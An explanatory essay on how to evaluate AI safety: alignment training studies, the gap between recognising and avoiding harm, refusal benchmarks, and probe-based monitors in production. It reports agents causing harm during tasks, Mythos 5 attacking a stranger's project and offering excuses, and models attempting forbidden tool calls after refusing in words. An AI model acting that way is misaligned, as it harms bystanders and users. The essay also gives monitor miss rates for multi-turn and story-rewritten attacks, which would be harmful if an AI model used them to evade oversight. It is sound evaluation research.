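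Other attempts to teach models good conduct through documents have had mixed results. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the scores. Later training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

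In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tested documents from the same collection on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on documents about AIs that behaved well, one on documents about AIs that behaved badly, and one on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning. On questions resembling the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst. On most chat tests, the first two did about equally well, and neither did worse than the third. On agent tasks, all three averaged about the same.

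In a test of concern for people's well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. This is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AIs in their training documents. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may make it easier for a model to detect alignment failures, which would help it learn good conduct later. It compares this to the benefit of including toxic data in pretraining. It adds that the documents might instead have made models better at detecting tests.

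Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had reported training that generalized well.

The two judgments are compatible, partly because Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalization. Their most obvious method, training on scenarios like the test, failed the wider audit. Their successful method also generalized less than it may seem. It trained the model on examples of advising a user, then tested it as an agent. Those roles are very different, but in both the examples and the test, someone can reach a goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The results therefore show generalization to a new role more clearly than to new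 kinds of wrongdoing.

Mythos 5 was presumably trained with these techniques, because Anthropic says it has used them in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet it still attacked a stranger's project. But the blackmail test presents an obvious ethical dilemma, whereas the harm in AISI's exercise came up during a long technical task. In AISI's replays, models often attacked without explicitly considering harm, and in those cases good ethical reasoning can't help much.

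Training that rewards finishing tasks may also counteract these lessons. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that encourage it, and AISI suspects that rewards for finishing tasks contributed to Mythos 5's excuses.

Some of the narrowness may come from the training examples. Anthropic's harmlessness training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues added tools the model didn't need and made the instructions more varied, but left the users' requests unchanged. Misbehavior on the agent tests then fell faster during training. If the main problem is lack of variety, ethical training within long technical tasks should help with cases like Mythos 5's, but if it is rewards for finishing tasks, developers will have to change those rewards too.

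## What should a safety evaluation measure?

Developers need to know whether a model that causes harm during a long task never considered the harm or considered it and went ahead. The first failure may require different training examples and the second different rewards, but a single safety score rarely distinguishes them. Evaluators can ask the model whether something is harmful, observe what it does, examine its hidden states, or train it further and observe it again.

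| Kind of test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: is this harmful? | The model labels such cases correctly when asked | Whether it notices the harm unasked and acts on it |
| Behavior: does it refuse or act? | It avoided harm in the cases tested | Why it did so, and what it would do in other cases |
| Internal measurement | Its hidden states carry information about harm | Whether the model uses that information, and whether the reading survives new wording |
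| Behavior after further training | Its good conduct survived that training | Whether it would survive other training |

### Good judges that behave badly, and the reverse

*SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) gave models a knowledge test and a behavior test on 275 harmful professional tasks. In one task, a user asks for a legal memo that plays down a client's privacy violations so that the firm keeps the client. The knowledge test had models classify whether each instruction had a clearly unsafe intent, and the behavior test had them work on the tasks as agents.

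| Model | Harmful tasks recognized when asked | Harmful tasks avoided as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.1% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 44.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0% | 77.7% |

The models called fewer than 4% of comparable harmless tasks unsafe, so they weren't simply calling everything unsafe. Anyone who relied on the knowledge test would have overestimated how safely all three act as agents. The knowledge score also depends on how the question is worded. Adding definitions of the risk categories raised Gemini's score to 91.3%.

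A model can also give safe answers without reliably recognizing which answers are safe. In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) noticed that models did better on safety tests when they wrote their own answers (94.9% on average) than when they chose between given ones (78.3%). The team then wrote matched questions in both formats and tested 14 models. The most extreme result came from MOSS-SFT, which gave safe written replies to 94.7% of the questions but chose the safe option for only 10.7%. On science questions, the average gap between formats was about five points, so trouble with multiple choice couldn't explain most of the gap on safety questions. The team concluded that some models had memorized what a safe answer sounds like without learning what makes it safe.

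A follow-up experiment supports this. The team fine-tuned two of the weakest models on the safe answers, and both then gave safe written replies every time. One model's multiple-choice score rose from 17% to 29%, while the other's fell from 11% to 7%.

The scoring probably exaggerated the gap, though. A model passed a multiple-choice question only if it chose the safe option in every ordering, so a model that always picked the first option would fail every question, even if it could recognize the safe one. These models are also long out of date. But the result is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a good refusal record can recognize harm.

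### Moral performance and moral competence

A knowledge test can also give too much credit for right answers. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* article by Haas and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. An agent that declines every spa booking for a pregnant client performs well in Mei's case, but a competent agent would decline the 40 °C tub and book the 32 °C pool.

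An evaluator can test for competence by changing one relevant fact, such as the temperature, and checking that the answer changes. The evaluator then changes an irrelevant fact, such as the client's name, and checks that the answer stays the same. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the *Nature* team believes that current tests do not prove competence in any model.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which puts more weight on conduct. They object that existing tests rely too much on ready-made scenarios with the morally relevant facts already highlighted. Agents at work must find those facts themselves, and the SEAM office agents often missed harms that depended on an earlier email.

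### What a refusal score leaves out

Even carefully designed behavior tests have their own difficulties. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on December 1. The index combines five evaluations, including one that checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Its score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals. One component, Scale AI's FORTRESS, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart. A model therefore loses points if it refuses everything or refuses whenever a dangerous subject comes up.

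The index deliberately begins with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Malicious tool calls are planned for a later version. A high score is good evidence that a model refuses clear-cut requests, but little evidence of whether an agent would notice the problem with Mei's booking.

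Like any refusal score, the index can't show whether a model that failed had missed the harm or ignored it. A refusal may also come from a separate filter rather than the model. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include such filters, but runs open-weight models without them. This approach suits customers choosing a product, but it makes the score weaker evidence about a model's own disposition.

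Tests of what a model writes can miss what it does with tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports 219 cases in which models refused in words and still attempted the forbidden tool call, even though their instructions stressed safety.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labeled non-harmful, and found that only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. The opposite mistake is common too. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) had outsiders audit 135 replies to harmful requests. A search for standard refusal phrases had counted all 135 as answers, but only 13 gave harmful help.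 Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in different words.

### Measuring recognition and avoidance on the same items

Separate totals for knowledge and behavior can't show how often a model recognizes a harm and causes it anyway. In *SafePro*, GPT-5-mini recognized 81.5% of the harmful tasks and acted unsafely on 55.6%. Because these figures add up to 137.1%, the model must have done both on at least 37.1% of the tasks, and it could have done both on as many as 55.6%. Missed harms could therefore account for anywhere from none to a third of the model's failures.

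An evaluator can settle this by recording both results for every item. Here is an invented example with 200 harmful items:

| | Avoided | Not avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized | 145 | 35 | 180 |
| Missed | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

This model recognizes 90% of the 200 harms and avoids 75%. In 35 of its 50 failures, it recognized the harm and went ahead, so those are failures of disposition. The other 15 are failures of recognition. It also avoided five harms without recognizing them, probably by luck or because something else triggered a refusal.

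Better recognition alone would prevent few of these failures. If the developer taught the model to recognize all 20 of the harms it missed, and the model avoided them at the same rate as the harms it already recognizes (145 out of 180), it would avoid about 16 of them instead of 5. That would reduce total failures only from 50 to about 39. Getting the model to act on what it already recognizes could prevent up to 35 failures.

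Strengthening the model's judgment may not be enough for those 35. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) studied cases in which models judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it. Interventions on the models' internals that strongly changed the judgment affected the choice of action much less, and less reliably.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this paired design. The researchers stop an agent's task just before a risky decision and have the model write its next thought and action. A panel of three language models then rates how clearly the thought shows that the model recognizes the risk and, separately, whether the action is safe. The team tested 20 models on the benchmark's 1,249 items.

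Models generally acted more safely when they evaluated the risk or predicted its consequences in their thoughts. But on items where the agent could not do what the user asked without causing harm, about half of Llama 3.1 8B's actions were unsafe even at the highest level of risk recognition. Across models, unsafe actions most often occurred when the model didn't recognize the risk in its thoughts and then carried out the request.

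This seems to conflict with the SEAM results, where models had recognized most of the harms they went on to cause, because the two papers measure recognition differently. SEAM asked models about the harm, while AURA-Eval counts only what a model volunteers. If an agent would recognize a harm when asked but never considers it during the task, SEAM would count that as a failure of disposition and AURA-Eval as a failure of recognition. An evaluator should therefore record both prompted and unprompted recognition. Reminders might help an agent that knows the harm but doesn't think of it, and would probably help less if the agent has already written that the action is dangerous.

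The evaluator should put the question to a separate copy of the agent, since asking can change what the agent does next, and give that copy exactly the information the agent had. The test also needs harmless counterparts, because otherwise a model that calls everything harmful would be scored as recognizing the harm in all 200 items. Thoughts are also harder to rate than actions. Shang and colleagues compared the majority verdict of five judge models with human labels and found that the two matched 68% of the time on recognition and 79% on the safety of the action.

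### Does an internal reading add anything to a refusal?

Probes could reveal recognition without asking the model anything, and could raise an alarm when a model is about to help with something harmful. They are useful for this only if they respond to the request itself and don't just predict whether the model will refuse. Mishra and colleagues describe a probe's score as a mixture:

score = a · J + b · P + noise

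A probe's score may combine a judgment of the request with the model's plan to refuse. If the plan has a large weight in the score, the probe is a poor safeguard, because whatever persuades the model to comply also lowers the score.

To see which part dominates, the team looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. Let π₁ be the chance that the first model's score ranks a request it refused above one it answered, and let π₂ be the same for the second model. The team then computed

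Π = π₁ + π₂ − 1

If both scores depend only on the request, any success for one model is a failure for the other. For example, if π₁ is 0.7, then π₂ is 0.3 and Π is zero. A positive Π means each score follows its own model's decisions. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. This difference confirms, on 15 models, that refusal is much easier to read at the end of the prompt. A direct estimate of the model's chance of refusing had a Π of 0.45.

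The reading that depends less on refusal was a weak detector. The team tested it on 2,248 reworded requests, such as harmful ones presented with a persuasive argument and harmless ones containing violent-sounding words. They allowed each detector as many false alarms as the model's own refusals produced, typically 4.5% of harmless requests.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
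| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 23% |
| Latent Guard, end of prompt | 44% |
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

Every probe was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of request, but on the reworded ones, Latent Guard did no better than counting words when applied at the end of the instruction. Applied at the end of the prompt, it caught harmful requests better than the model's refusals did, mostly because it was a more sensitive measure of the model's reluctance, and partly because the phrase search had missed some refusals. Of the 38 ways of reading hidden states, all those that clearly caught more than the model's refusals also closely followed the model's own decisions.

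The one exception was probes trained on at least 500 examples of each class. They were much better than refusals at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that contained alarming words, without following the model's decisions. But at the same cutoff, they flagged more than half of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a probe that separates the classes well can raise mostly false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Llorente-Saguer's probes caught 79.7% of harmful requests on average while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and 100,000 requests arrive:

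- 100 are harmful, and the probe flags 0.797 × 100 ≈ 80 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the probe flags 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 of them.
- The share of flags that are correct is 80 / (80 + 999), or about 7%.

For half of its flags to be correct, the probe would have to flag only about 0.08% of harmless requests while still catching as many harmful ones.

AUROC does not show this problem. ShieldGemma, a released safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same test but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. Under the same assumptions, about 3% of its flags would be correct. Llorente-Saguer therefore recommends always reporting the share of harmful requests a detector catches at a low false-alarm rate.

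A probe can be useful even if only 7% of the requests it flags are harmful. It narrows 100,000 requests to about 1,080 that include four-fifths of the harmful ones, and a slower, more accurate system can then check all the flagged requests. Blocking every flagged request would be a bad idea, because more than 900 of every 1,000 blocked users would have done nothing wrong.

### Monitors in production

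Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read hidden states that Gemini computes anyway, so they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each request. When choosing the cutoff for flagging a request, the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

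Very long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in large amounts of code. The team's selected probe, which scores short stretches of text and takes the highest result, missed 3%. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests. If one request in 1,000 were a short, direct attack, about 12% of its flags would be correct.

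The team relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either system alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Kramár and colleagues report that their selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over a conversation and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as a story. They also say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. The monitor they studied judges only what users send, not what Gemini writes back, so its good performance wouldn't be evidence that Gemini itself is disposed to avoid harm.

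Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal states into readable text. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A translation can give a reviewer more information than a probe's single score, but it is harder to check because nobody has an independent record of what the internal state meant.

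### Testing again after more training

Testing a model after further training matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can fine-tune them. It can reveal differences that an ordinary behavior test misses. Yang and colleagues' Qwen models refused equally often before further training but relapsed at different speeds during it. But a model can pass for reasons unrelated to disposition. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining because they started with so little of the dangerous knowledge.

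Evaluators can't test every dataset that someone might later use to train a model further. Yang and colleagues suggest examining the model's hidden states first, which takes less compute than running many rounds of training. The small differences they found can't yet be used to predict reliably which models will return to harmful behavior.

### If only behavior matters

One could object that safety evaluations don't need to measure recognition. The agent's choice to book or decline the hot tub affects Mei in the same way whether the agent recognizes the danger or only reacts to a keyword. On this view, evaluators should run better behavior tests and leave the model's internals to scientists.

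The objection is right about what makes a model safe, but an evaluation has to predict behavior in cases nobody has tested. A model that causes harm 1% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of causing none in 300 independent test cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), yet over a million tasks it would cause harm about 10,000 times. Even this calculation assumes that the real tasks resemble the tests.

Small differences between test and use can change whether an agent acts safely. Shang and colleagues took scenarios in which agents had acted safely and changed them so that no one could review the action before it took effect. In 45 of 86 cases (52.3%), the agent then acted unsafely. In one scenario, models held back from sharing customers' personal data with an outside party in the original version, but shared the same data when the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable. An evaluator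 who tested only the original version would have missed the unsafe behavior.

More varied behavior tests would catch this failure, and AURA-Eval is a behavior test. Measures other than behavior might predict failures no one has thought to test for. The *Nature* team makes this argument for moral competence, writing that proof of it "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Evaluators could check this prediction by measuring recognition, competence and hidden states on one set of tasks and seeing which of them improves forecasts of a model's conduct on a very different set.
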